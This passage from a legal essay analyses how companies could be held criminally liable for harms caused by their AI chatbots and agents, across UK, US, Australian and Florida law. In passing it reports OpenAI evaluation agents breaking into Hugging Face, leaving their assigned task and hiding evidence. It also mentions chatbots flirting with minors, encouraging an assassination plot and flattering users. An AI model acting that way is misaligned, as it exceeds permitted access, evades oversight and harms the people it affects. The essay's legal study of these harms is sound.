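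The crime also required wilfulness, and the appeals court did not let the jury infer it by combining facts that were each innocent. The jurors had to find either that some employee wilfully failed to file the reports or that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its duty. There was evidence of indifference, since staff had noticed the odd withdrawals and not asked about them. In 1997 the lawyers Hagemann and Grinstein argued that the case was about wilful blindness, and that later readers had overemphasized the idea of adding up employees' knowledge.

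Other courts have been wary of the doctrine. In 2004 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in a securities fraud case that a company's fraudulent state of mind must normally belong to an official who made or approved the false statement. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the government accused a contractor of hiding conflicts of interest from the nuclear regulator. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia threw out the verdict, partly because the jury could have combined separate pieces of information to find that the company knew its claims were false, even if no employee knew it. Both cases were civil, but they are likely to worry prosecutors because criminal courts are usually stricter about guilty minds.

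These limits seem right. In the earlier companion chatbot example, four people at a company each knew one fact about why the chatbot would flirt with children. By pooling these facts, a court could say that the company knew the chatbot would do this. Pooling would not show that the company wanted it to, so it would not support a conviction for a crime that requires intention.

### Section 250

Section 250 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026. Under it, if a senior manager commits an offence while "acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority", the company commits it too. The rule covers every offence under the law of England and Wales, Scotland or Northern Ireland, and applies to partnerships as well as companies.

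The definition of a senior manager, which is similar to the one in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, covers anyone with a significant role in deciding how "the whole or a substantial part" of the organization's activities are run, or in running them. Meta's head of generative AI would probably qualify, and a chief ethicist who can stop a launch by refusing to approve it might too. An ethicist who only sends comments would not, and neither would a contractor who rates answers.

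Lawyers are likely to argue in court over the phrase "substantial part". A chatbot may be nearly all of a small company's business but only one of a large company's hundred products. If judges measured the part against the whole company, a person with the same job and power over the same number of users might count as a senior manager at the small company but not at the large one. That would restore some of the advantage large companies had under the identification doctrine.

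The Act does not define authority, but it can't mean permission to commit the crime, since few companies give that. Chambers reads it as covering acts of a type the manager had authority to do, or that someone in the position would ordinarily do. On that reading, a manager who approves chatbot rules would be acting within that authority when knowingly approving a criminal one, but not when burgling a neighbour's house. *Apparent* authority depends on how the manager's position looks to outsiders, so a private instruction not to approve rules about children might not protect the company from liability. CMS, in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), expects disputes over authority, and apparent authority in particular.

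Unlike the American rule, section 250 does not require the manager to have meant to benefit the company. According to Osborne Clarke, a company can be liable even when it is the victim of its own manager's crime. Nor can the company defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions, as it can under Britain's failure-to-prevent offences. A company with excellent training and careful reviews could therefore be guilty of a crime committed by one executive who ignored both.

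Section 250 replaced a narrower version of the same rule. HSF Kramer (2026) explains that, from 26 December 2023, a senior manager's crime counted as the company's only if it was an economic crime, such as fraud. For other crimes, prosecutors had to use the identification doctrine. They can still use it, because section 250 repeals the 2023 provisions but does not abolish the older doctrine. CMS lists some of the crimes the new rule adds, including illegal access to computers, pollution, and destroying documents needed for an investigation.

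The Act also applies to foreign companies, but a company is not guilty under section 250 if all the criminal conduct happened outside the United Kingdom and the company would not have been guilty had the conduct been its own. If an executive in California approved a rule that led a chatbot to give criminal advice to someone in Leeds, the company would argue that approving the rule was the only conduct and that it happened in California. Prosecutors would argue that the advice was part of the conduct and reached Leeds. No court has decided this question.

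Meta is unlikely to be liable under section 250 for its old standards, because it removed the passage on children in August 2025. Attribution also requires a person to have committed an offence, and there may have been none, however disgraceful the decision to approve the document was. The English offence of sexual communication with a child, for example, applies to an adult who communicates for sexual gratification, which presumably was not why anyone at Meta approved the document.

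### One approval under four rules

Suppose a company in London sells a chatbot subscription. A product lead discovers that some of the most loyal subscribers want to break into a partner's phone and read the messages. They cancel when the advice doesn't work. The lead approves a rule that classes these requests as acceptable, hoping that the break-ins succeed and the customers stay. The senior manager who runs the whole chatbot business signs the rule without reading it. The chatbot starts helping, and several users get into their partners' phones.

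We assume that the lead is guilty of helping the users commit a computer crime, and that the American rules could apply to the same facts.

| Rule | Is the company guilty? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *Respondeat superior* | Yes, through the product lead | Nothing, because the lead acted on the job and partly for the company's benefit |
| Identification | Probably not | A guilty mind at the top: the lead is too junior, and the senior manager did not know |
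| Collective knowledge | It makes no difference | The manager has no knowledge to add to the lead's |
| Section 250 | Probably not | A crime by a senior manager |

The company has a guilty employee, a written rule and the signature of a manager who could have stopped it. Strangely, the signature doesn't help the prosecution under the British rules, because the manager didn't know what the page said. If the manager had read it before signing, the company would be guilty under section 250. Before June 2026, the company would probably have escaped liability even then, because breaking into a phone was not on the list of economic crimes and the manager may not have had the complete control that the identification doctrine requires.

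Prosecutors could try to get around the manager's ignorance. They might show that the lead ran a substantial part of the business in practice, and so was a senior manager too, or that the manager had heard complaints about the rule and chose not to investigate, which could amount to wilful blindness. An email from the manager saying "don't tell me what's in this one, I'll just sign it" would be strong evidence of wilful blindness.

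Even when a crime does not require knowledge, a manager who signed a rule unread may be hard to convict. If a user died because of the rule, prosecutors might consider gross negligence manslaughter, which requires a very bad breach of a duty of care. Honey Rose, an optometrist, was convicted of this offence after she failed to look properly at images of an eight-year-old boy's eyes. The images showed signs of a dangerous build-up of fluid in his brain, and he died five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2017 because the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have known had she looked. A manager who had not read the rule could make a similar argument.

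The British rules therefore give senior people a reason not to read documents, which is the same problem that arose when blame depended on what each individual knew. Under the American rule, their failure to read a document does not protect the company, because the company can be guilty through the person who did read it.

### When nobody has a guilty mind

In a different version of the example, the product lead forbids help with breaking into phones, the raters follow that instruction, and the engineers test the chatbot properly, but it gives the advice anyway. None of the four rules then makes the company guilty of a crime of intention, because there is no guilty person whose state of mind a court could attribute to it. Collective knowledge would help only if different employees had each known some of the warning signs, and only for a crime that can be proved by showing knowledge instead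 of intention.

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, considered cases of this kind in its July 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the law*. The paper describes problems but does not recommend solutions. The Commission warns that the law may have responsibility gaps of its own, with no person or company liable for some harms, and sees particular difficulty with offences that require intention or knowledge.

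Judges faced a simpler version of this problem in a Singapore contract case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). During a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, one company's trading program sold coins at about 250 times the market price. The buyers' side argued that the seller must have known the price was a mistake, but no human at the company had been watching. The Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known and believed when he wrote the program, because the program only did what he had told it to do.

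This approach works well when a company trains a chatbot to follow a written behaviour policy, because a court can ask what the drafters knew and wanted. It works much less well for a reply that the drafters tried to prevent, because their state of mind is then evidence against the company's guilt.

The Law Commission also mentions the more radical option of making some AI systems legal persons that could be liable themselves. It is cautious about whether current systems are advanced enough for this.

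#### Treating the system as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would keep the responsibility with the company. In "The Extended Corporate Mind" (2020), he adapts an idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and always consults it. They argued that the notebook serves as Otto's memory and so is part of his mind. Diamantis thinks a company's algorithms can be part of its mind in the same way. If a bank's software stores a fact or selects which loans to refuse, he argues, the law should sometimes treat the bank as knowing the fact or intending the refusals.

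Diamantis's later article "Employed Algorithms" (2023) gives a more practical test. A company employs an algorithm if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. When an employed algorithm causes harm that would be a crime or a civil wrong if a human employee had caused it, the company should be liable as it would be for the employee. For example, a bank that replaces a racist loan officer with a program that also discriminates by race should be just as liable as before. Diamantis worries that companies will otherwise automate work partly to escape liability.

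Civil law already does something like this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

OpenAI controlled the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and ran the evaluation for its own purposes, so it probably employed them in Diamantis's sense. The company could not easily defend itself by saying that the agents had left their assigned task, because the Hilton case shows that an employee can disobey orders and still make the employer guilty. Under Diamantis's approach, prosecutors could treat the break-in much as if OpenAI's staff had done it. Under the existing rules, they would need to show that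 someone at OpenAI had the guilty mind for a hacking offence, and nobody there is known to have had one.

The main objection is that a human employee who commits a crime is guilty, so the law has some guilt to attribute to the company. If an algorithm has no guilt, a court that convicts the company of intentional wrongdoing has invented the intention. Diamantis can reply that the law should look at how a system behaves. An agent that searches for a password, tries it on a stranger's computer and hides the evidence acts as if it had a purpose. This reasoning fits some agents, but it seems forced for a chatbot that answers a question about train times without detecting why the user wants to know.

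Working out how much control each company had would also be difficult. One company might train a model, another write its system prompt and a third run the chatbot on its website. All three could have some control over the system and some benefit from it. Courts have long dealt with similar disputes about workers whom one firm lends to another, so the difficulty is likely to make trials expensive but is not a reason to reject the idea.

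Diamantis's proposal is most attractive when the victim wants compensation. The company chose to use the system, profits from it and can afford insurance, so it should usually pay. But a conviction for an intentional crime is a public accusation that somebody meant to do wrong. The careful company in this example should not be convicted of such a crime, because the accusation would be false.

#### Punishing the system itself

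In "Punishing Artificial Intelligence" (2019), the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch ask whether the law could convict the AI instead. In one of their examples, two artists gave a program about $100 in bitcoin a week to buy random items on an illegal online market. The program bought ecstasy pills, among other things, and the artists exhibited its purchases in Switzerland. Police seized the exhibition but did not charge anyone. The artists at least knew what sort of market it was, but Abbott and Sarch are mostly interested in cases where no person's fault adequately explains what a system did.

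They think the theoretical case for punishing an AI system is stronger than it looks. An AI system lacks a guilty mind, but the law already punishes companies by attributing people's mental states to them, and some offences require no guilty mind. The law could also define a machine's intention by its behaviour, for example by whether it gathers information and changes its actions to bring about a result. Punishment might express society's condemnation and deter developers, who would not want to lose a valuable system.

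Even so, Abbott and Sarch reject the idea of convicting machines, which would require major changes to the law and might encourage people to think that machines deserve rights as well. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for people, such as new offences for careless development, together with wider civil liability.

The conclusion is right, and the point about deterrence supports it. Deleting a model is supposed to frighten its developer, so the threat is aimed at the developer. A fine would threaten the developer more directly, and a judge could adjust its size.

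### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida may provide the first serious test of these ideas in a criminal case. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner with murder. A year after the shooting, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), investigators determined that Ikner had asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition, when the campus was busy and where crowds would be.

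Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said that ChatGPT would be facing murder charges if it were a person (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). His office cited a state law under which someone who "aids, abets, or counsels" an offender can be as guilty as the offender.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available on the internet and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). She said the company had proactively shared information with the police and was still cooperating.

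#### What prosecutors would have to prove

Florida's standard jury instructions require a helper to have consciously intended that the crime be committed, and to have done or said something meant to assist it. Since ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would need to find a person who had that intent and whose guilt they could attribute to OpenAI. Even under the broad American rule, this would have to be an employee who wanted a user to commit murder, and it is extremely unlikely that one exists.

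Knowing in general that some users are dangerous is unlikely to be enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a civil claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack on a nightclub in Istanbul by letting the group use their platforms. It did so mainly because the companies had offered the same services to everyone and had not consciously taken part in the attack. OpenAI could make much the same argument about ChatGPT. Prosecutors would reply that ChatGPT wrote its answers itself, which makes the help more direct but does not show that anyone at OpenAI intended it.

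A written admission could change that. In 1993 a hired killer in Maryland murdered three people by following instructions in a book called *Hit Man*. When the victims' families sued, the publisher accepted for the purposes of the legal argument that it had intended criminals to use the book, because it hoped to win on free speech alone. A federal appeals court let the lawsuit go ahead in 1997, and the publisher later settled.

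A behaviour policy could take the place of that admission, but only if it were extraordinarily bad. A rule that lets a chatbot explain how a gun works serves hunters, novelists and millions of other people, so it is almost no evidence of murder. A rule telling the chatbot to keep giving advice after a user has announced a plan to kill someone would be far stronger evidence, because it would show that its drafters knew what kind of help they were permitting. Prosecutors would still have to rule out other purposes, such as keeping the user talking until a human could intervene.

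The state has subpoenaed every OpenAI policy and piece of internal training material on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, from March 2024 to April 2026, with the date of any change. It has also demanded organizational charts for three dates, including the day of the shooting, and the names and titles or roles of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. Investigators could use these documents to work out who was responsible for a rule, but they would need messages or witnesses to establish what that person intended.

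Manslaughter might be an easier charge than murder. In Florida it can rest on *culpable negligence*, roughly a reckless disregard for human life, so prosecutors would not have to show that anyone wanted the shooting. In 1999 state prosecutors charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance company, with murder and manslaughter over the 110 deaths in a 1996 plane crash, after its workers had mishandled oxygen generators that went into the cargo hold. They dropped those charges in a deal two years later. Against OpenAI, prosecutors would need evidence that staff had ignored a serious danger. They would also have to persuade a jury that ChatGPT's answers helped cause the deaths, even though Ikner could have found the information elsewhere.

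Florida has not publicly announced any charges against OpenAI. At the end of September, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described the investigation as looking into possible charges.

#### The civil suit and the new proposal

On 1 June 2026 Uthmeier also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that OpenAI and Altman ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The evidence a company leaves behind is much better suited to proving these allegations than to proving murder. The state can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff told one another, and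 does not have to prove that anybody wanted a shooting.

In September a federal judge sent the case back to a state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month the state asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing models without third-party safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The widow of one of the men killed at the university has sued separately and, in that case, disputes OpenAI's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protects it.

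Uthmeier evidently sees the limits of existing criminal law. On 8 September he proposed a law that could make companies criminally liable when their AI systems take part in crimes. It would cover any business with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Penalties would include fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that a court could also suspend a company's activity in the state. Florida's legislators cannot consider the proposal before March 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

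Uthmeier's reasoning resembles Diamantis's test of control and benefit. He said a chatbot cannot face charges but the company that "designed it, trained it, and collected the subscription" can. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that, at the same press conference, he asked how aware executives had been of the crimes and what "intentionality" there was in the design.

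His office has not specified what a company would have to know or intend, and the proposal's effect depends on that. If the law required intent, prosecutors would have the same trouble they have now. If it required neither knowledge nor intent, OpenAI could be convicted because ChatGPT gave an answer that everyone at the company had tried to prevent. Recklessness would be a better standard. A company would then be guilty if the people in charge of its behaviour policy knew of a serious risk that the chatbot would help with violence and unreasonably left the policy as it was.

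## Finding fault in a company's systems and precautions

A prosecutor who relies on attribution has to find a guilty person before the company can be guilty. Some laws and proposals instead base the company's liability on *organizational fault*, meaning fault in its culture, systems or precautions. This helps when a bad rule has passed through several departments and nobody can prove what any one person there was thinking.

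### Corporate culture

Australia put a version of this idea into its federal Criminal Code in 1995. Part 2.5 treats a company's conduct and its state of mind separately. Anything an employee, agent or officer does within the actual or apparent scope of their work counts as the company's act. If the crime requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, the prosecution must also prove that the company "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence.

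The prosecution can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager, which is close to ordinary attribution. It can also prove it without a guilty person at the top, by showing that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the offence, or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey the law in question.

The Code defines corporate culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company, or in the part of it where the offence happened. This is broader than the everyday meaning, because it covers a single written rule as well as unwritten habits. Suppose a bank's handbook forbids staff to help customers hide money, but its managers give the biggest bonuses to the branches that do it most. The handbook wouldn't protect the bank from liability if the bonuses showed that managers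 tolerated the crime. A court can also consider whether the employee who committed the offence reasonably expected a senior manager to approve it.

The Australian Law Reform Commission's 2020 review of corporate crime found that prosecutors had hardly used these provisions. Parliament has excluded Part 2.5 from important areas of business law, and a corporate culture is hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt. The provisions may have done more good outside the courts. Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues in *Catching the corporate conscience* that they have led companies and regulators to take compliance systems seriously.

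### Systems intentionality

Bant proposes a more specific test, which she calls *systems intentionality*. Unlike a person, a company can't remember what it is trying to do, so it needs procedures to keep acting consistently as its staff come and go. Because these procedures exist to achieve something, a court can examine how a system works and decide what the company that adopted it intends. On her account, the intention is in the system itself and the system is not just evidence of it, so the court doesn't have to guess at a separate corporate state of mind.

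Policies and practices also count as systems. A policy is a more general kind, and a practice is one that developed without anyone planning it. The model also applies when software has replaced all the people in a system.

### The college that removed two safeguards

In 2024 two judges of Australia's highest court, the High Court, adopted reasoning of this kind in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*. Captain Cook College sold online diplomas for up to 20,000 Australian dollars. The government paid the college, and each student owed the government the fee plus 20%. Students took on the debt if they were still enrolled on a "census date", two weeks into each unit of study. The college found most of its students through agents, who earned commission only on students still enrolled on that date. Some agents signed up people who had no computer or did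 not understand that they were borrowing money. The college recorded more than 200 complaints between 2014 and 2016.

Two safeguards limited the damage. About 48 hours after a person applied, college staff phoned them, without the agent present, to check that they understood the debt and could do the course. If a new student then never went online and did not answer repeated calls and emails, the college withdrew them before the census date.

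Managers knew what happened without these safeguards, because a partner firm, Sero, taught some of the college's courses without them. A review in late 2014 found that about 85% of the Sero students who passed the first census date had never logged in.

In 2015 agents began complaining that the college's enrolment process was difficult, and took their recruits elsewhere. In August a manager wrote to the chief executive urging him to keep both safeguards, but the college dropped them on 7 September. After that, agents could phone the college themselves while sitting with the applicant, and staff stopped withdrawing students they could not reach.

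| | Ten months before the change | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Course enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrolments that passed the first census date | 806 | 6,032 |
| Share of these with no login | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Fees the college kept for these no-login enrolments | $2.0 million | $46.1 million |

The college stopped enrolling students that December, after the government capped its loans, but went on claiming fees for existing ones until September 2016.

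The consumer regulator sued under a law against "unconscionable" business conduct, which expressly covers a "system of conduct". The college replied that it had not intended its agents to mislead anyone and that the risk came from the government's loan scheme. The High Court of Australia dismissed the college's appeal. Chief Justice Stephen Gageler and Justice Jayne Jagot did not need Bant's model to reach this result. They held that the law did not require the college to have intended its agents to misbehave. The college knew that misconduct was common and took advantage of it.

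Justice Michelle Gordon cited Bant and wrote that "Corporations 'think' and act through systems". To raise its profits, the college had removed controls that it knew protected students, and she inferred that it intended the harmful enrolments that resulted. Justice James Edelman also found intent, because the college had chosen those enrolments as a means to profit. The regulator did not have to show that any individual had made that choice. He compared a company to an Australian football team, which can score a point when an opponent, rather than one of its own players, puts the ball through.

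Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, says that Gordon and Edelman endorsed reasoning consistent with her model, and that Justices Simon Steward and Robert Beech-Jones arguably endorsed Gordon's analysis. If so, four of the seven judges support at least part of Bant's model.

Edelman's argument is convincing about the withdrawals, because keeping students it would previously have removed was the means by which the college made its extra money. The argument is less convincing about the phone calls. The college would have earned just as much if its agents had found thousands of keen students honestly, which suggests that the deception was a side effect that managers foresaw and accepted. It seems more accurate to say that the college knew about the harm from the calls than that it intended it.

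This was a civil case, so the regulator did not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The judges could also have found against the college without deciding whether it intended the harm. A criminal court might be more cautious about finding an intention that no human being had. But Bant points out that neither Gordon nor Edelman limited the reasoning to this law.

The High Court of Australia also held an individual liable as an accessory. Blake Wills was chief operating officer of the college's parent company and, from 20 November 2015, the college's acting chief executive. The regular chief executive had admitted liability shortly before the trial. Wills argued that he could not be an accessory unless he knew that the college's conduct was against conscience. The judges held that he only had to know the facts that made it so and take part in the conduct. He had discussed the Sero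 findings, chaired the meeting at which managers decided on the changes, and overseen their introduction. He was therefore liable from 7 September, more than two months before he became acting chief executive.

Edelman illustrated the distinction with an employer who notices odd wiring on a truck's brakes, thinks nothing of it and sends the truck out. If the truck kills someone, that employer is not an accessory to dangerous driving, but an employer who realised that the wiring put the public at real risk is, even if they would not have called the driving "dangerous". By the same reasoning, to be an accessory, a product manager at a chatbot company would have to know what a rule allowed and that children would use the chatbot, but would not have to know that this was unlawful.

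Gordon listed the kinds of evidence that can reveal a company's system, including staff scripts, bonus criteria, audit results and the default settings of automated programs. A chatbot company would have most of these. In *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, the law firm Sparke Helmore includes AI chatbots among the systems the ruling affects. The firm advises companies to ensure nobody can remove a safeguard without first testing the effects and getting approval.

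### Robodebt

The YourLifeChoices article *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, published a week after the ruling, extends the ruling's reasoning to wrongdoing through AI and, more tentatively, to Robodebt. Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover what it believed were overpaid welfare benefits.

The program's main fault was that it spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a man earns $26,000 in the first half of a tax year, loses his job, and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The program divides the $26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and treats him as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight he was on benefits. The government then demands money back unless he can prove otherwise. Officials had previously checked many of these discrepancies by hand, for example by contacting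 employers.

Bant's model fits this well, although a government department is not a company. The department adopted a system that turned averages into debts, so it intended to raise debts from averages. It also knew that many of those debts would be wrong, because a yearly total cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. As at the college, an organization removed a check that was costing it money, and people were left with debts.

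A royal commission needed documents and witnesses to establish whether officials knew that the Robodebt scheme was unlawful, because the system's design does not show this. In 2023 the commission reported that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging was inconsistent with the law, and it called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The commission also used a sealed chapter to refer individuals to other bodies. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of the department that ran the scheme, had together breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025. Investigators found that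 particular people had done wrong, even though the fault in the system explained how the harm happened.

### Failing to prevent a crime

Britain has concentrated on precautions. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone associated with it, such as an employee or an agent, pays a bribe to win business for it. Prosecutors do not have to show that any manager knew about the bribe, but the company has a defence if it proves it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery.

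Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment firm with about 30 staff, tried this defence in 2018. It had reported the bribes to the authorities itself, and it argued that a small firm in an open-plan office did not need elaborate rules. The jury convicted it, but by then the company was dormant and had no assets, so the judge imposed no penalty.

Parliament later created a similar offence for fraud, in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which took effect in September 2025. The prosecution must prove that:

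- the organization is large, which means that it meets at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets;
- a person associated with it committed one of the listed fraud offences;
- that person intended to benefit the organization or its clients.

The organization is then guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. It only has to prove this on the balance of probabilities, but jurors who think it exactly as likely as not that the procedures were reasonable should convict. Placing this burden on an individual facing prison would be a serious departure from the presumption of innocence. It is easier to justify for a large company, which cannot go to prison and knows far more about its own procedures than a prosecutor does.

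If a salesman at an AI company tells a hospital that a diagnostic program passed tests it failed, the company could be guilty under section 199 even if nobody senior knew. But if the company's chatbot generates the same false claim with no human involved, section 199 doesn't apply, because the chatbot is not a person and cannot commit fraud.

### An offence for harm by AI systems

Slabe wants to fill this gap by replacing the associated person's crime with harm caused by an AI system. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the law, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offence would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence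 to prevent the system from causing, materially assisting or encouraging such harm.

Slabe prefers this approach to treating an AI system as an employee, as Diamantis suggests, for three reasons. First, under *respondeat superior*, a company's safeguards have no bearing on its guilt. Second, Diamantis would have courts infer a state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, and that pattern may be hard to prove. Third, under Slabe's preferred approach, prosecutors would not have to fit a machine's behaviour into a crime defined for people.

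The first reason is the strongest, because a trial about safeguards would examine decisions that people at the company actually made, such as whether to monitor the agents. The second is weaker than it looks. Slabe cites the complexity and expense of technical investigations as a problem for Diamantis, but Slabe's offence also needs difficult technical evidence, since prosecutors would still have to prove that the system caused the harm.

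Slabe accepts strict liability for some purposes, such as a missed deadline for reporting an incident, and is sympathetic to it when the aim is to compensate victims. But convicting a company that can prove it did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. It might also deter useful work, since AI has a very wide range of beneficial uses, whereas society loses little if strict liability discourages some firms from transporting nuclear waste. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, goes further and recommends both strict liability and corporate governance offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. Slabe's approach seems fairer for serious crimes, since a conviction would then mean that the company had been at least careless.

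A civil claim may never reach court. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing it, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry. A criminal court could order a company to withdraw a model or build a compliance programme under supervision, whatever the victim's commercial interests.

The proposal has gaps. Because the defendant must have developed and deployed the system, the offence might not cover a company that built its product on somebody else's model, or the developer of that model. The harm threshold would also exclude some serious cases. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion in December 2021 that he planned to assassinate the Queen. "That's very wise," it replied. He later broke into royal grounds with a crossbow, and the judge who sentenced him found that the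 chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason. Police arrested him before he hurt anyone, so there may not have been enough harm for a prosecution under Slabe's offence.

### Evidence from the design of the AI system

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest looking in the AI system itself for evidence of fault. Their framework organises evidence for use under existing laws. They propose no new offence and do not want AI systems to become legal persons. A court would examine a system's *goal-directedness* as a proxy for intent, its *predictive processing* for foresight, and its *safety architecture* for the care that people took. The court would then draw a graph of how the user, the developer, the company running the system and any other AI systems influenced one another, and use it to divide responsibility among the people and companies involved.

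One example is a Cruise self-driving car that hit a pedestrian in October 2023 and then dragged her while trying to pull over. Its sensors had detected her, but the software misclassified the collision and carried out its standard manoeuvre. Since no driver had decided to do this, and engineers had designed the manoeuvre without adequately allowing for someone trapped under the car, a court looking for negligence should ask how they designed and tested it.

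Safety architecture is probably the most useful of the three features, because people decide which safeguards to build. Goal-directedness is riskier evidence, because training can give a system a tendency that its makers did not want, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery. Bant's model has a similar weakness if courts assume that a company wanted whatever its system does. In the college's case, the judges also had the Sero findings and the commercial reasons for the change. A court should want comparable evidence about an AI system before finding intention.

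### The Meta standards under the three approaches

None of these laws applies directly to Meta's chatbot standards, but they would lead a court to ask different questions about them.

Under the corporate culture provisions, the passage on children looks like excellent evidence. It was a rule in the part of the company that built the chatbots, so it counts as corporate culture under the Australian Code. Meta would point to its other policies, but a company's culture can tolerate conduct that its policies forbid. It would be harder to show that the culture encouraged or tolerated a *crime*, because there may not have been one. An employee, agent or officer would also have to carry out the criminal conduct, and a chatbot is none of these.

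Under systems intentionality, if raters and engineers applied the passage, Meta had a system that permitted sensual replies to children, and Meta knew it did. Intention is harder to establish. The college needed the unsuitable students to make most of its new money, but there is no public evidence that Meta needed chatbots to talk sensually to children to make a profit.

The decisions about AI companions more closely resemble the college's. If the state's account is right, safety staff warned of a danger and a senior person refused a control that would have reduced it. However, Meta declined to add a safeguard, while the college removed one it already knew worked. The college's managers could compare their own results with Sero's. What Meta knew would depend on its internal tests and on whether anyone had seen them when it made the decisions.

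Slabe's offence would fit Meta's corporate structure, because the company both developed and deployed its chatbots. Prosecutors would still have to prove that a child was harmed and that the chatbot caused the harm. Meta would then have to defend its precautions, including a review process that approved the passage. The internal tests in which its chatbots often broke company policy would be even more damaging if Meta had the results and left the chatbots available to children.

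Mukherjee and Chang's framework would focus on the product itself, including its filters, its age checks and its lack of parental controls. An expert could test how often an archived copy of the model flirted with users who said they were 13. The results would be good evidence of how much care Meta took, but not of who wrote the passage or why.

### Paper rules and missing records

Bant's model still works when a written policy misstates what staff do, because it covers a company's everyday systems as well as its documents. The college's contracts required agents to behave fairly, and the college trained and tested its agents and kept registers of complaints. Its chief executive described a "very robust and rigorous" process for selecting and monitoring agents. The lower court concluded that these measures were not enough to protect students, and found no evidence that any of the college's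 officers believed they worked.

Failure-to-prevent offences are more vulnerable to this problem because a company defends itself by describing its procedures. A chatbot company could hire consultants, write a 90-page risk assessment and hold an annual training day without changing any of its chatbot's replies. Jurors may struggle to tell whether such a programme is any good. Prosecutors should therefore ask what the company did when a procedure found a problem. A company that delayed a launch because of a bad test result has much better evidence of care than one that filed the result and launched on time.

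Companies may also stop writing things down. The Sero review was important evidence of what the college and Wills knew, and a cynical executive might conclude that commissioning it was a mistake. Under systems intentionality, having fewer records makes it harder for the regulator to prove its case, but under a failure-to-prevent offence it mostly hurts the company, which has to prove that it took reasonable care and will struggle to do so without records or tests. This is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the company.

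Chatbot companies would also find it difficult to leave all their rules unwritten, because they cannot expect consistent ratings from 1,000 contractors who are instructed only by word of mouth. But they can replace a rule with a training signal, such as users' clicks, that rewards the same behaviour without describing it. Investigators would then need access to the model and the training records, and someone who could explain them in court.

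A defence based on precautions has a deeper problem when people chose the harmful behaviour. If a company instructs its chatbot in a written policy to flirt with children, it is odd to accuse the company of failing to prevent the flirting it ordered. The defence might even succeed if the company deliberately made one exception to otherwise excellent safeguards, because its lawyers could present extensive evidence of those safeguards.

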